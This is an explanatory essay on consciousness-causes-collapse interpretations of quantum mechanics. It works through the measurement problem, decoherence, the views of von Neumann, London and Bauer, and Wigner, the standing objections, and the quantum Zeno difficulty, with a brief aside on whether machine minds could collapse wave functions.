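# Consciousness-Causes-Collapse Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics and Machine Minds

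## The measurement problem and the proposal that consciousness solves it

Quantum mechanics, the physical theory of atoms, electrons and light, often assigns an object a combination of several states, such as a combination of two places, although anyone who looks for the object finds it in only one. Physicists call the change from the combination to the single result "collapse", and they disagree about what causes it and whether it happens at all. Consciousness-causes-collapse interpretations are a family of proposals that conscious experience causes it. The physicist Eugene Wigner gave the idea its best-known statement in 1961. It has never been popular among specialists, but some philosophers and physicists have recently begun to express it in equations.

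### An electron in two places

Take an electron that can be in place $a$ or in place $b$, and write the two states as $|a\rangle$ and $|b\rangle$. The electron's wave function, the mathematical object that gives its quantum state, can be either of these. It can also be

$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha|a\rangle + \beta|b\rangle .$$

This is a superposition: a quantum state that combines two or more distinct states, each with a number in front. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the amplitudes. They are complex numbers, so each has a size and also a phase, an angle that works like the position of a wave in its cycle. The Born rule turns amplitudes into probabilities: the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. If $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.8$, someone who looks will find the electron at $a$ in 36% of trials and at $b$ in 64%. (Every quantum state is a superposition of some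 other states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* points out, so "in a superposition" is always short for a superposition of particular alternatives. Here the alternatives are places.)

One might suspect that the electron simply sits at $a$ in 36% of trials and at $b$ in the others, and that nobody knows which. Interference shows that this is wrong. Let $a$ and $b$ be two narrow slits in a barrier, and let the electron travel on to a screen. Write $\psi_a(x)$ and $\psi_b(x)$ for the waves that reach the point $x$ on the screen from each slit. The probability that the electron lands at $x$ is then

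$$P(x) = |\alpha|^2|\psi_a(x)|^2 + |\beta|^2|\psi_b(x)|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}\left[\alpha\beta^*\psi_a(x)\psi_b^*(x)\right].$$

An electron at one unknown slit would give only the first two terms. The last term depends on both slits. It is positive where the two waves arrive in step and negative where they arrive out of step, so after many electrons the screen shows bright and dark bands. Physicists measure the strength of the bands by their visibility, the difference between the highest and lowest arrival rates divided by their sum. With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, on a part of the screen that an electron is equally likely to reach from either slit, the rate varies between 0.04 and 1.96 times its average, and the visibility is 0.96. The visibility would be zero if each electron were at one unknown slit.

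### Adding a detector and a person

Now put a detector next to the electron, in a ready state $|R\rangle$. A working detector ends up in state $|D_a\rangle$ if the electron is at $a$ and in state $|D_b\rangle$ if it is at $b$:

$$|a\rangle|R\rangle \rightarrow |a\rangle|D_a\rangle, \qquad |b\rangle|R\rangle \rightarrow |b\rangle|D_b\rangle .$$

The arrows stand for the Schrödinger equation, the law by which wave functions change over time. It is deterministic, and it is also linear, meaning that a superposition of two starting states always evolves into the same superposition of their two end states. Those two facts about the detector therefore settle what happens to the electron in the superposition:

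$$\left(\alpha|a\rangle + \beta|b\rangle\right)|R\rangle \rightarrow \alpha|a\rangle|D_a\rangle + \beta|b\rangle|D_b\rangle .$$

The detector is now part of the superposition and has no single reading. The electron and detector are entangled, which means that the state of the pair cannot be described by combining a state of the electron alone with a state of the detector alone.

Then a person looks at the detector. Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, add this step to bring out how odd the result is. If the person also obeys the Schrödinger equation, and $|P_a\rangle$ and $|P_b\rangle$ are the states of seeing one reading or the other, the end state is

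$$\alpha|a\rangle|D_a\rangle|P_a\rangle + \beta|b\rangle|D_b\rangle|P_b\rangle .$$

Calling in a second person to check would lengthen each term by one factor and leave both terms standing.

In each term of the formula above, the person sees a sharp reading, not a blurred pointer. Okon and Sebastián distinguish this superposition of perceptions from a perception of a superposition, in which a person has one definite experience of a detector that is itself in two states. Quantum mechanics also permits the second case, but nobody has ever reported it, so a complete theory has to explain the absence of both.

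### Why the bands vanish without a collapse

With a detector at the slits that can tell the two paths apart, the bands on the screen disappear. Popular accounts often credit this to somebody's knowing which way the electron went, but entanglement alone is enough. The density matrix makes this plain. It is a table of numbers that yields the statistics of every possible measurement on a system, including a system that has become entangled with something else. For the electron before it meets the detector, the table is

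$$\rho = \begin{pmatrix} |\alpha|^2 & \alpha\beta^* \\ \alpha^*\beta & |\beta|^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal terms are the Born-rule probabilities. The off-diagonal terms represent the interference, and the same product $\alpha\beta^*$ appears in the last term of the formula for the screen.

Schlosshauer (2019), in *Quantum Decoherence*, shows that the detector leaves the diagonal of this table unchanged and multiplies the off-diagonal terms by the overlap $\langle D_b|D_a\rangle$ (or, for the lower one, its complex conjugate), which measures how similar the two detector states are. If the detector responds identically to both slits, the overlap is 1 and the bands are unchanged. An overlap of one half reduces the off-diagonal terms to 0.24 and the visibility to 0.48. If the two detector states are perfectly distinguishable, the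 overlap and the visibility are both 0.

The bands would vanish even if nobody read the detector. Schlosshauer explains that the electron's path only has to become correlated with something whose measurement could in principle reveal the slit. This is not evidence for or against a role for consciousness, because the pattern on the screen is the same whether the detector is merely entangled with the electron or someone has read it and a real collapse has followed. If the patterns differed, a person at the detector could signal instantly to a person at the screen by choosing whether to read the detector, and quantum mechanics rules out such signals.

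Decoherence is the loss of observable interference when a system becomes entangled with its surroundings, without any collapse. Outside the laboratory, air molecules and light constantly cause it, just as a detector does in an experiment, and it happens extremely fast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (2003), a dust speck $10^{-5}$ cm in radius floating in air loses interference on a scale of $10^{-12}$ cm after a nanosecond. This is why nobody sees interference between two positions of a chair.

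It is tempting to conclude that decoherence has also produced an outcome. After a perfect detection the electron's table has 0.36 and 0.64 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, exactly the table for an electron that really is at one unknown place. But the state of the whole, with $|E_a\rangle$ and $|E_b\rangle$ for the surroundings, is

$$\alpha|a\rangle|D_a\rangle|E_a\rangle + \beta|b\rangle|D_b\rangle|E_b\rangle ,$$

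and both terms are still in it. The interference now belongs to the electron, the detector and the surroundings jointly, and only a measurement on all of them together could bring it out. In practice no one can gather up every scattered photon, so the loss is permanent for all practical purposes. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), a review of recent work, accordingly credits decoherence with explaining why interference goes unobserved and leaves the question of why one particular result occurs as a separate problem.

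### The measurement problem and its rival answers

Textbooks deal with this by adding a second rule, called collapse. When somebody measures a system, its state jumps to one of the components of the superposition, with the probability given by the Born rule. Collapse is sudden and random, whereas Schrödinger evolution is smooth and deterministic, so it matters when each rule applies. The measurement problem is to explain when and why collapse happens. Textbooks say that it happens on measurement, but they don't define measurement. It could be when the detector clicks, when the light reaches the person's retina, or when the person becomes aware of the reading. The detector is made of atoms, and atoms obey the Schrödinger equation, so it is hard to see why a large enough collection of them should be exempt.

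The gap is harmless in everyday physics. The physicist John Bell described the working rule: when in doubt, treat more of the apparatus as quantum, until doing so makes no practical difference to the predictions. But the rule does not explain what actually happens to the electron and the detector. Bell thought that either the wave function leaves something out or the Schrödinger equation is not exactly right.

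The main proposals differ over what to give up. On the many-worlds interpretation, there is no collapse, and both terms of the superposition are real, each containing a copy of the person who sees one result. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions. The wave function guides their motion, and these positions, called "hidden variables", determine which result occurs. Spontaneous-collapse theories alter the Schrödinger equation so that wave functions collapse by themselves, very rarely for a single particle and almost at once for anything the size of a detector. Other proposals treat the wave function as a record of information and collapse as an update of that record. On the consciousness-collapse view, collapse is a real physical event that consciousness triggers.

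Physicists are far from agreeing on how to interpret quantum mechanics. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reported a *Nature* survey of 1,101 respondents, of whom 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation (a loose name for the traditional textbook view), 17% an information-based approach, 15% many worlds, 7% Bohm's theory and 4% spontaneous collapse. The results did not list the consciousness-collapse view separately.

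### What the consciousness-collapse view claims

The philosopher David Albert objected in 1992 that a law of physics cannot depend on the word "conscious", which has no exact meaning in ordinary language. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, reply that one can fix the meaning. They use the word for phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. The definition does not require intelligence or the ability to talk about oneself. The reply seems right as far as it goes. It makes the question of whether a system is conscious definite, but it gives no way to answer that question for any particular system, so the view has to borrow a theory of consciousness from elsewhere.

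The view also needs the idea of a physical correlate of consciousness: the set of physical states that match a system's conscious states one to one. In the running example, split the person into the eye and the unconscious parts of the nervous system, $|N\rangle$, and the physical correlate, $|C\rangle$. Up to the last step the electron, the detector and the nerves are all in the superposition, and the detector's click has settled nothing. When the signal reaches the correlate, Schrödinger evolution would give

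$$\alpha|a\rangle|D_a\rangle|N_a\rangle|C_a\rangle + \beta|b\rangle|D_b\rangle|N_b\rangle|C_b\rangle ,$$

which is a superposition of two different experiences. According to the consciousness-collapse view, such a state either cannot occur or cannot last. The whole chain collapses, to the first term with probability 0.36 or to the second with probability 0.64. The person has no say in which, because the Born rule still sets the odds, and so wishing for $b$ does not make $b$ any likelier.

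Chalmers and McQueen see several attractions in the proposal that consciousness collapses the wave function. It takes the textbook rule for measurement at face value and gives "measurement" a non-arbitrary meaning. It preserves what every observer is sure of, that observations have definite results. It also gives consciousness a causal role in the physical world, which philosophers have found hard to explain.

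The view that consciousness causes collapse does not have to imply dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are fundamentally distinct, though this is the usual objection to it. If consciousness is a complex physical property, the view amounts to an unfamiliar physical law about that property. For readers who lean towards dualism, Chalmers and McQueen point out circular reasoning in the standard objections. Physicists reject the view because it is dualist, while philosophers reject dualism because physics leaves no gap for a mind to act in, yet collapse seems to be such a gap. These replies answer two objections but provide no evidence for the view, and Chalmers and McQueen both say they have considerable sympathy for many worlds. They consider the biggest challenge to be finding workable laws for how consciousness would cause collapse.

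Two other ideas are often confused with this one. The older is that measuring a thing disturbs it. Paul Dirac, in his 1935 textbook, attributed the jump to the disturbance that measurement involves, but such a disturbance is an ordinary physical interaction and needs no mind. It also doesn't solve the problem. The detector above disturbs an electron as little as a detector can, leaving one at $a$ exactly where it was, yet the superposition still spreads to the detector.

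The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that collapse produces consciousness, the reverse of the consciousness-collapse view, so evidence for one theory would not be evidence for the other. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) describes collapse as a gravitational effect. A superposition of two arrangements of mass lasts on average for a time $\tau \approx \hbar/E_G$, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $E_G$ is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements. A lone electron might take thousands of years or more to collapse, and a 10 kg cat far less than $10^{-43}$ seconds. Collapse produces a moment of consciousness when the superposition is suitably organised and shielded from its surroundings, as Penrose and Hameroff propose happens in protein tubes inside neurons.

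### Two questions

The consciousness-collapse view is testable in principle. Collapse and decoherence both remove the off-diagonal terms from the electron's own density matrix, but only collapse removes them from the density matrix of the whole entangled system. An experimenter who could show interference in an entire conscious system, or show that it fails where the Schrödinger equation predicts it, would therefore have evidence about the view. Chalmers and McQueen add that the view's predictions depend on which theory of consciousness it is combined with, and that quantum computers may already rule out the simplest combinations.

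A computer might also be a conscious system of this kind, since the definition of consciousness does not refer to neurons. If the physical correlate of consciousness can exist in silicon, a machine could collapse wave functions as a person supposedly does. Whether a given machine would do so depends on which theory of consciousness is true and on whether the machine's states ever enter a superposition that its consciousness could collapse.

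## What von Neumann, London and Bauer, and Wigner argued

Histories of the consciousness-collapse view usually begin with the mathematician John von Neumann's 1932 book, *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, and go on to a 1939 booklet by the physicists Fritz London and Edmond Bauer and a 1961 essay by Wigner. Of the four, only Wigner plainly held that consciousness changes the physical course of events. What the other three meant is disputed.

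### Von Neumann's movable boundary

Von Neumann set out the two textbook rules, Schrödinger evolution and the random jump on measurement. Using both raised a consistency problem, because the mathematics does not fix where the measured system ends and the observer begins. One physicist might apply the jump to the electron as soon as it meets the detector. Another might use the Schrödinger equation to describe the electron and detector together, and apply the jump only when a person reads the detector. If their predictions differed, physicists would have to find out where the boundary lies.

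The two physicists make the same predictions. For the electron with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, the first predicts a jump to $a$ with probability 0.36 or to $b$ with probability 0.64. The second predicts the entangled state $0.6|a\rangle|D_a\rangle + 0.8|b\rangle|D_b\rangle$, then a jump to one of its two terms with the same probabilities. In both cases, later measurements on the electron will have the statistics of the density matrix with 0.36 and 0.64 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

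Von Neumann proved the general result. One can repeat the step with the person's eye, optic nerve and brain, since each link only copies the distinction between $a$ and $b$ from the one before it.

Von Neumann concluded that the boundary between the observer and the observed system is largely arbitrary and can lie deep inside the observer's body. It must lie somewhere, because all we can learn from experience is that an observer has made some observation. He also held that subjective perception is new relative to the physical world and cannot be reduced to it. Many later authors read these remarks as saying that collapse happens in the mind.

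Laudisa (2025), in *Between Myth and History*, argues that von Neumann's text does not support reading him as saying that consciousness causes collapse. His remarks on consciousness take up four pages of a 445-page book, and when he introduced collapse, he wrote that the "how" remained unexplained for the present. Laudisa also argues from von Neumann's theorem about the boundary between observer and observed. If collapse were a real event with a real trigger, it would happen at a definite link in the measurement chain, and von Neumann could hardly have called the boundary arbitrary.

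On this account, the stronger reading of von Neumann, that minds reduce superpositions, comes from commentators. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony wrote in 1963 that von Neumann said almost nothing about the observer's consciousness, yet credited him with this view by the end of the same article. Wigner, who had known von Neumann since their school days in Budapest, cited him in 1961 only for the movable boundary between observer and observed system.

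Laudisa makes a good case that von Neumann never asserted the consciousness-collapse view, but showing that he rejected it is harder. Agnosticism fits the text best. Chalmers and McQueen also read him as neutral, but they point out a problem with the word "arbitrary", because the theorem covers later measurements on the electron but not measurements on the electron and the detector together.

Suppose that someone could test whether the pair is in exactly the state $0.6|a\rangle|D_a\rangle + 0.8|b\rangle|D_b\rangle$. If no collapse has happened, the pair passes every time. If the detector has already caused a collapse, the pair is in the first term in 36% of trials and then passes with probability 0.36, and it is in the second term in 64% of trials and then passes with probability 0.64. The overall pass rate is

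$$0.36^2 + 0.64^2 \approx 0.54 .$$

So the theorem explains why ordinary experiments cannot locate the collapse, and it leaves room for extraordinary ones that could.

### Two readings of London and Bauer

London and Bauer wanted to give a short, simple account of measurement theory. They included the observer in the wave function along with the object and the apparatus, and got a superposition with three factors in each term, like the one for the electron, the detector and the person. They wrote that a coupling between an object and a measuring device "is not yet a measurement". In their view, only the observer has a "faculty of introspection" and can say "I am in this state" and, on that basis, assign the object a definite value.

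In their most quoted passage, London and Bauer deny that a mysterious interaction between apparatus and object produces the new wave function. They write that "only the consciousness of an 'I'" can separate itself from the old wave function and set up "a new objectivity" by attributing a new wave function to the object.

Most readers have taken this as a causal claim. Primas and Esfeld (1997), in *A Critical Review of Wigner's Work on the Conceptual Foundations*, hold that London and Bauer unmistakably gave human consciousness the capacity to select one term from the superposition. Chalmers and McQueen find the idea clearer in London and Bauer than in von Neumann, and quote their further statement that nobody would ever obtain a new wave function without the observer's "effective intervention".

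The philosopher Steven French has argued since 2002 for a different reading of London and Bauer. London knew Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, which studies how objects present themselves in experience, and French thinks a causal role for consciousness would make no sense in that setting. Wiltsche and Berghofer (2026), in *Wave Function Realism and the Mathematization of Nature*, compare the quantum observer to an experienced driver, who attends to the traffic as a whole and notices the gear stick only when something goes wrong and calls for a step back. The observer likewise steps back from the entangled whole and judges "I am in this state". On this reading, "collapse" is a name for that change of stance. The Schrödinger equation holds throughout, nothing pushes on the electron, and the observer cannot choose the result.

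The wording supports both readings. "Attributing" a wave function to an object sounds like a change of description, while an "effective intervention" sounds like a cause. But the two readings differ physically. On the causal reading, the superposition ends when the observer becomes aware of the result, so an outside experimenter with perfect control over the laboratory would find no interference between the two terms. On the phenomenological reading, the experimenter would still find interference. Only the causal reading is a version of the consciousness-collapse view. The phenomenological reading avoids the odd idea that minds act on electrons, but it doesn't explain why the observer finds $a$ and not $b$.

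### Wigner's friend

Wigner's essay, "Remarks on the Mind-Body Question", starts from a claim about what physics is for. Laussy's *Wigner61a* quotes its central statements, that quantum mechanics provides only probability connections between successive impressions of the consciousness, and that the content of the consciousness is an ultimate reality. The argument is a story about a friend who watches for a flash of light, and with the letters used so far, it runs as follows.

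1. An object produces a flash if it is in state $|a\rangle$ and none if it is in state $|b\rangle$. It is in the superposition $\alpha|a\rangle + \beta|b\rangle$. The friend looks, and Wigner does not.
2. Wigner applies the Schrödinger equation to the object and the friend together. If $|F_a\rangle$ and $|F_b\rangle$ are the states of having seen a flash and having seen none, the result is $\alpha|a\rangle|F_a\rangle + \beta|b\rangle|F_b\rangle$.
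3. Wigner asks whether there was a flash. The friend says yes with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and no with probability $|\beta|^2$. Nothing is wrong so far, since Wigner can treat the question as his own measurement on the friend.
4. Wigner then asks what the friend had experienced before the question. The friend replies that the matter was already settled: there had been a flash, or there had not.
5. If that is true, the pair was already in one of the two terms before Wigner asked anything. Wigner called the superposition absurd, because it would mean that the friend had been "in a state of suspended animation" until he spoke.
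6. If an atom had taken the friend's place, the superposition would have been the correct description, and experiments could in principle have confirmed it. The relevant difference between the atom and the friend is that the friend is conscious.
7. A linear equation that takes $|a\rangle$ to a friend who saw a flash, and $|b\rangle$ to a friend who saw none, must take the superposition to both. Since only one occurs, the equations cannot be linear for conscious beings. Wigner expected them to be "grossly non-linear".

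One could avoid this conclusion by denying that the friend has experiences. Wigner thought this unnatural and close to solipsism, the doctrine that only one's own mind exists.

The argument is weak where it infers from the friend's reply that there was no superposition. Hugh Everett, the physicist who originated the many-worlds interpretation, had told nearly the same story in 1956 (Lawrence, 2025, *The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios*). In Everett's version, observer A measures something in a sealed room and writes the result in a notebook. Observer B later comes in, reads the notebook and claims to have created the result. A replies that the result was already known, and that a third person could make the same claim about B. Everett's solution was to keep every term of the superposition and treat observers as machines with memories. Each term then contains an observer who remembers one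 result.

On this approach the friend's reply is just what the linear equation predicts. A friend in state $|F_a\rangle$ will answer yes to the question "Did you have a definite experience before I asked?", and so will a friend in state $|F_b\rangle$. By linearity,

$$\left(\alpha|a\rangle|F_a\rangle + \beta|b\rangle|F_b\rangle\right)|\text{silent}\rangle \rightarrow \left(\alpha|a\rangle|F_a\rangle + \beta|b\rangle|F_b\rangle\right)|\text{yes}\rangle .$$

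The friend is certain to say yes even though the superposition has never ended, so the conversation is not evidence of a collapse. Wigner later gave a more direct reason, that we have never felt ourselves to be in such superpositions. But the same calculation implies that nobody in one would report feeling it.

Wigner's argument therefore works only for someone who already accepts that there is a single result. It also assumes that lifeless matter never causes collapse, whatever its size. Given both assumptions, the exception has to come in somewhere between the atom and the friend, and consciousness is a natural place to put it. Someone who thinks that detectors cause collapse can agree that the friend had a definite experience and leave consciousness out. (Physicists have since proved theorems about versions of the story with several observers.)

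Wigner presented his conclusion modestly, writing that he would not be greatly surprised if his article shared the fate of earlier ones on the subject, which had turned out to be either wrong or unprovable. He suggested looking for phenomena in which consciousness modifies the usual laws of physics, and observing infants for signs of consciousness awakening.

### Why Wigner gave the view up

Solipsism was one of Wigner's reasons. In 1961 he had used it as an objection to denying the friend's consciousness, but his own starting point led towards it. Primas and Esfeld quote a 1964 article in which he placed the collapse in "my consciousness, since I am the only observer". In 1977 he hoped for a deeper theory that would not embrace solipsism. In 1983 he wrote that physicists who want to avoid it should stop treating observation as a basic concept and try to describe observations, including those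 of other people and animals, by quantum mechanics.

The other reason concerned large objects. In 1970 the physicist H. Dieter Zeh published the first paper on what later became known as decoherence. In *John Bell's Varying Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2014), Zeh recalls that Wigner helped get the paper published and suggested inviting Zeh to a conference at Varenna that year. Zeh argued that a large apparatus constantly interacts with its surroundings and so cannot have a wave function of its own. That undermines the second step of Wigner's argument, which treats the friend and the object as sharing a wave function, isolated from their surroundings.

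Wigner changed his mind slowly. Primas and Esfeld date his first doubts about treating instruments as isolated quantum systems to 1978, eight years after Zeh's paper. He later concluded that quantum mechanics does not apply to the detailed behaviour of large bodies, and in 1984 he credited Zeh's work with persuading him. According to Ballentine's *A Meeting with Wigner* (2019), in a public discussion in 1987 Wigner distanced himself from the idea that consciousness plays a direct role in measurement.

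There is also a letter. Brandt (2004), in *Deconstructing Wigner's Density Matrix Concerning the Mind-Body Question*, describes writing to Wigner after a conference in 1978 to ask which non-linear equation he had in mind. Wigner replied that he was now more inclined to propose a linear equation for the density matrix, though this would make the theory non-deterministic. The simplest rule of that kind leaves the diagonal terms alone and shrinks the off-diagonal ones at a steady rate $\lambda$:

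$$\rho_{ab}(t) = \rho_{ab}(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Such a rule can apply to any large object and needs no reference to minds.

Brandt had also asked about a table in the 1961 essay whose off-diagonal terms include a factor $\cos\delta$, but Wigner no longer remembered it. Brandt suggests that $\cos\delta$ is the overlap $\langle F_b|F_a\rangle$ between the friend's two states. This overlap falls to almost zero extremely fast for anything as complicated as a person, and Brandt notes that the same would happen for a complex measuring automaton, conscious or not.

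None of this refutes the view that Wigner abandoned. Brandt's table describes only the object, whereas Wigner had argued about the object and the friend together, and decoherence leaves both terms of the larger superposition in place. But Zeh's work did remove a reason for singling out the friend. Once interference is unobservable at the detector, no ordinary observation suggests that anything further happens when a person looks.

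### The standing objections

Primas and Esfeld base their objection on laboratory practice. Computers routinely record and process experimental data before anybody sees them, and geologists date rocks by radioactive decays that happened long before there were people. It seems perverse to hold that these measurements were unfinished until someone read the results. But by von Neumann's theorem, when someone finally reads a record, the statistics are the same whether it was in a superposition until then or definite all along. The objection therefore does not show that the view conflicts with the data, though a believer has to accept a lot, including decays that had no definite date until they affected a conscious being.

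Shimony objected that the view doesn't explain why observers agree. This is a problem if each mind collapses only its own copy of the wave function. But if collapse is a physical event, the first person to look leaves the electron, the detector and the record in a single term of the wave function, and everyone who looks later will find the same result.

**Imprecision.** Even if consciousness is defined as subjective experience, Albert's objection still has some force, because a law of physics needs a sharp condition for when it applies. Chalmers and McQueen rely on the widely defended assumption that a system either definitely has experience or definitely lacks it. If there are borderline cases, perhaps when someone is falling asleep, it would be indefinite whether a law triggered by consciousness applied in them.

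They also point to theories that state mathematical conditions for consciousness. The best known is integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's irreducible cause-and-effect structure and measures the amount of consciousness by a number, $\Phi$. Two such theories that disagree about which systems are conscious place the collapse at different links of von Neumann's chain, and a joint measurement like the one with the 54% pass rate could in principle distinguish them. This seems a good answer to Albert, because it turns the uncertainty about what is conscious into an unknown quantity that experiments might narrow down. Until they do, the consciousness-collapse view remains a family of theories.

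The philosopher Peter Lewis, whom Chalmers and McQueen quote, finds the non-physical minds of dualism "mysterious at best", especially if they act on matter. The materialist version of the view avoids them by supposing that being conscious is the same thing as having $\Phi^*$, the property of having integrated information above some threshold. The theory then needs one new law, which is that when a system has $\Phi^*$, collapse occurs with the probabilities of the Born rule. The drawback is that this fundamental law would concern a complicated property of whole systems, while the known fundamental laws concern simple things such as mass and charge.

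A dualist version needs two laws. One specifies which physical states give rise to which experiences, much as Newton's law specifies which gravitational field goes with which mass. The other specifies how experiences bring about collapse. This is property dualism, on which consciousness is a basic feature of the world alongside mass and charge, and it does not require a soul. Philosophers commonly reject it with an argument from causal closure:

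1. Every physical effect has only physical causes.
2. Consciousness has physical effects.
3. Therefore consciousness is physical.

The reason to accept the first premise, causal closure, is that physics seems to leave no gap for anything else to fill. Anyone who believes that consciousness triggers collapse thinks there is such a gap, so the premise assumes they are wrong. Chalmers and McQueen point out that this is circular, and that causal closure therefore gives no independent reason to reject dualism combined with the consciousness-collapse view.

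They are right, but the point removes less opposition than it may seem to. Many-worlds and Bohm's theory have no collapse and so no gap, which gives a physicist who prefers either on other grounds a reason to accept the first premise. The gap is also narrow, because consciousness would determine when a collapse happens, while the Born rule fixes the probability of each result. Whether this gives consciousness any real influence over behaviour is a separate question.

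In 1961 Wigner maintained that nobody could formulate the laws of quantum mechanics consistently without referring to consciousness, but Bohm had already published a counterexample in 1952. Allori and Bricmont explain Bohm's theory in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025). The wave function always obeys the Schrödinger equation, and a second equation gives each particle a velocity that depends on the wave function at the positions of all the particles. If the particles' starting positions are distributed according to the squared magnitude of the wave function, their later positions are too, and the theory reproduces the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics. In the example of the electron, both terms of the superposition survive, but the detector's particles are arranged as one reading or the other, whether or not anyone looks.

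So consciousness is not needed. Chalmers and McQueen accept this but reply that the existence of rivals cannot by itself count against an interpretation, or it would count against all of them. The interpretations' drawbacks have to be compared. Bohm's theory requires influences between distant particles that are hard to reconcile with relativity, but theories of real collapse face a similar difficulty, so the consciousness-collapse view has no advantage there. It also has to add a law linking collapse to consciousness, though this gives consciousness a causal role. People who do not think that consciousness needs such a role have little reason to accept the extra law.

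### How many physicists hold the view

Few physicists seem to accept that consciousness causes collapse. Since 1993, the physicist Henry Stapp has defended a version in which the mind also chooses what to measure. In a poll at a 2011 conference on quantum mechanics, 2 of 33 participants said that the observer plays a distinguished physical role, such as collapsing the wave function by consciousness. Another 18 said that the observer is fundamental to applying the theory but has no special physical role. The sample is too small to show much about physicists in general.

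The *Nature* survey of 2025 is much larger, although fewer than one in ten of the more than 15,000 researchers emailed replied. Its main results do not list the view that consciousness physically collapses the wave function, but other answers give a rough idea of how many respondents might hold it. Anyone who does should regard the wave function as real. Gibney reports that 36% of respondents did so, while 47% considered it a useful tool and 8% thought it describes subjective beliefs. Many of the 36% will favour interpretations that give consciousness no role. Copenhagen supporters who regard the wave function as real are more likely to hold the view, and they made up about 10% of the whole sample (29% of the 36% who chose Copenhagen). That figure is also a loose guide, since some respondents gave answers that did not fit their chosen interpretation.

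## Why consciousness cannot simply forbid superpositions

Wigner expected the equations of motion for conscious beings to be non-linear but never wrote them down. Anyone who tries must first decide which quantity collapses when a person looks at a detector.

### What collapses when someone looks

Physicists call a measurable quantity, such as position or energy, an observable. The states in which an observable has one definite value are its eigenstates, and that value is an eigenvalue. In textbook quantum mechanics, measuring position leaves a system in an eigenstate of position, and measuring energy leaves it in an eigenstate of energy. Chalmers and McQueen call this a variable locus of collapse, because the observable that collapses depends on what someone measures. In a fixed-locus theory, the same observable collapses every time.

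Stapp's theory has a variable locus, meaning that consciousness collapses whichever observable the person is consciously observing. Stapp says the observer selects the observable by putting a question to nature, such as whether a particle's spin is up or down, and that the choice of question comes from a further process that quantum theory does not describe. McQueen and Chalmers (2016), in *Applying mathematical theories of consciousness to quantum collapse theories*, object that without an account of when this process happens, the theory does not explain when collapse happens, which was the original problem. If the content of experience determined the observable instead, seeing a ball in a certain place would collapse the ball's position. But people sometimes have the experience of seeing one ball when there are two, or none, so the theory would need a rule for which object collapses, if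 any.

A fixed-locus theory avoids these difficulties by making consciousness itself, or its physical correlate, the thing that collapses. The relevant states are total conscious states, meaning everything it is like to be a particular person at a particular moment. The detector and the electron collapse along with the experience because they are entangled with the brain, so nobody has to specify what the person was looking at. The theory assumes that the physical correlate of consciousness is an observable. Chalmers and McQueen admit that this assumption is substantial, since not every physical property is an observable.

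A property is called superposition-resistant if a law of nature either forbids its superpositions or makes them unstable. In the simplest version of the consciousness-collapse view, consciousness is absolutely resistant, so superpositions of different total conscious states never occur. Physicists already use similar prohibitions, called superselection rules, one of which forbids superpositions of the proton's charge and the neutron's.

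One can turn such a rule into a law of collapse by dividing time into short steps of length $\Delta t$. During each step, the state evolves according to the Schrödinger equation. If a person's consciousness is in a superposition at the end of a step, it collapses to one of the components with the probability given by the Born rule. The law is the limit of this process as $\Delta t$ shrinks to zero. It has no adjustable numbers, and it agrees with Wigner's belief that a superposition of experiences is absurd. But it fails because it is mathematically the same as having someone outside measure the person's conscious state continuously.

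### The quantum Zeno effect

Suppose that a sleeper's physical correlate of consciousness has just two states, unconscious, $|u\rangle$, and conscious, $|c\rangle$, and that if left alone it would flip completely from $|u\rangle$ to $|c\rangle$ in a time $T$. Leaving out a phase that makes no difference to the probabilities, its state at time $t$ is

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right)|u\rangle + \sin\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right)|c\rangle .$$

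The Schrödinger equation rotates one state continuously into another. Eigenstates with different eigenvalues are at right angles to each other, so a system can get from $|u\rangle$ to $|c\rangle$ only by passing through superpositions of the two.

Now let someone check the sleeper $N$ times at equal intervals. By the first check the state has rotated only slightly, and the Born rule gives a probability of $\cos^2(\pi/2N)$ that the check will find the sleeper unconscious. If it does, the state collapses back to exactly $|u\rangle$ and the rotation has to start again. The probability that every check finds the sleeper unconscious is therefore

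$$\left[\cos^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2N}\right)\right]^N .$$

With a single check at time $T$, this probability is zero, and the sleeper is certainly awake. It rises to 0.25 with two checks, 0.78 with 10, 0.976 with 100 and 0.998 with 1,000.

The reason is that the chance of a flip in a short interval grows with the square of the interval's length. If there are ten times as many checks, each interval is a tenth as long and the chance of a flip in it is about a hundredth as large, so the overall chance falls to about a tenth. In the limit of continuous checking it falls to zero. (*Every* check is the important word here. As *Understanding the quantum Zeno effect* points out, a system can also flip and flip back. With two checks, the sleeper is unconscious at the end with probability 0.5, although the probability of being unconscious at both checks is only 0.25. Both numbers approach 1 as the checks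 become more frequent.)

This is the quantum Zeno effect, named after the Greek philosopher who argued that a flying arrow cannot move. Chalmers and McQueen (2022), in *Zeno Goes to Copenhagen*, credit Alan Turing with the first description of it and cite a 1990 experiment in which frequent measurement slowed a quantum system down. The effect depends on the chance of a change growing with the square of the time elapsed. If the chance is instead proportional to the time elapsed, as it is for exponential decay, then halving the interval halves the chance and doubles the number of intervals, so checking makes no difference. *Dynamical Consequences of Strong Entanglement* remarks that such a system behaves classically in this respect.

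### Why nobody would ever wake up

If consciousness can never be in a superposition, a sleeping person behaves like a system under continuous measurement, and the probability that they ever wake is exactly zero. Someone already awake would be stuck with one unchanging experience. If the early universe contained no consciousness, none could have appeared later.

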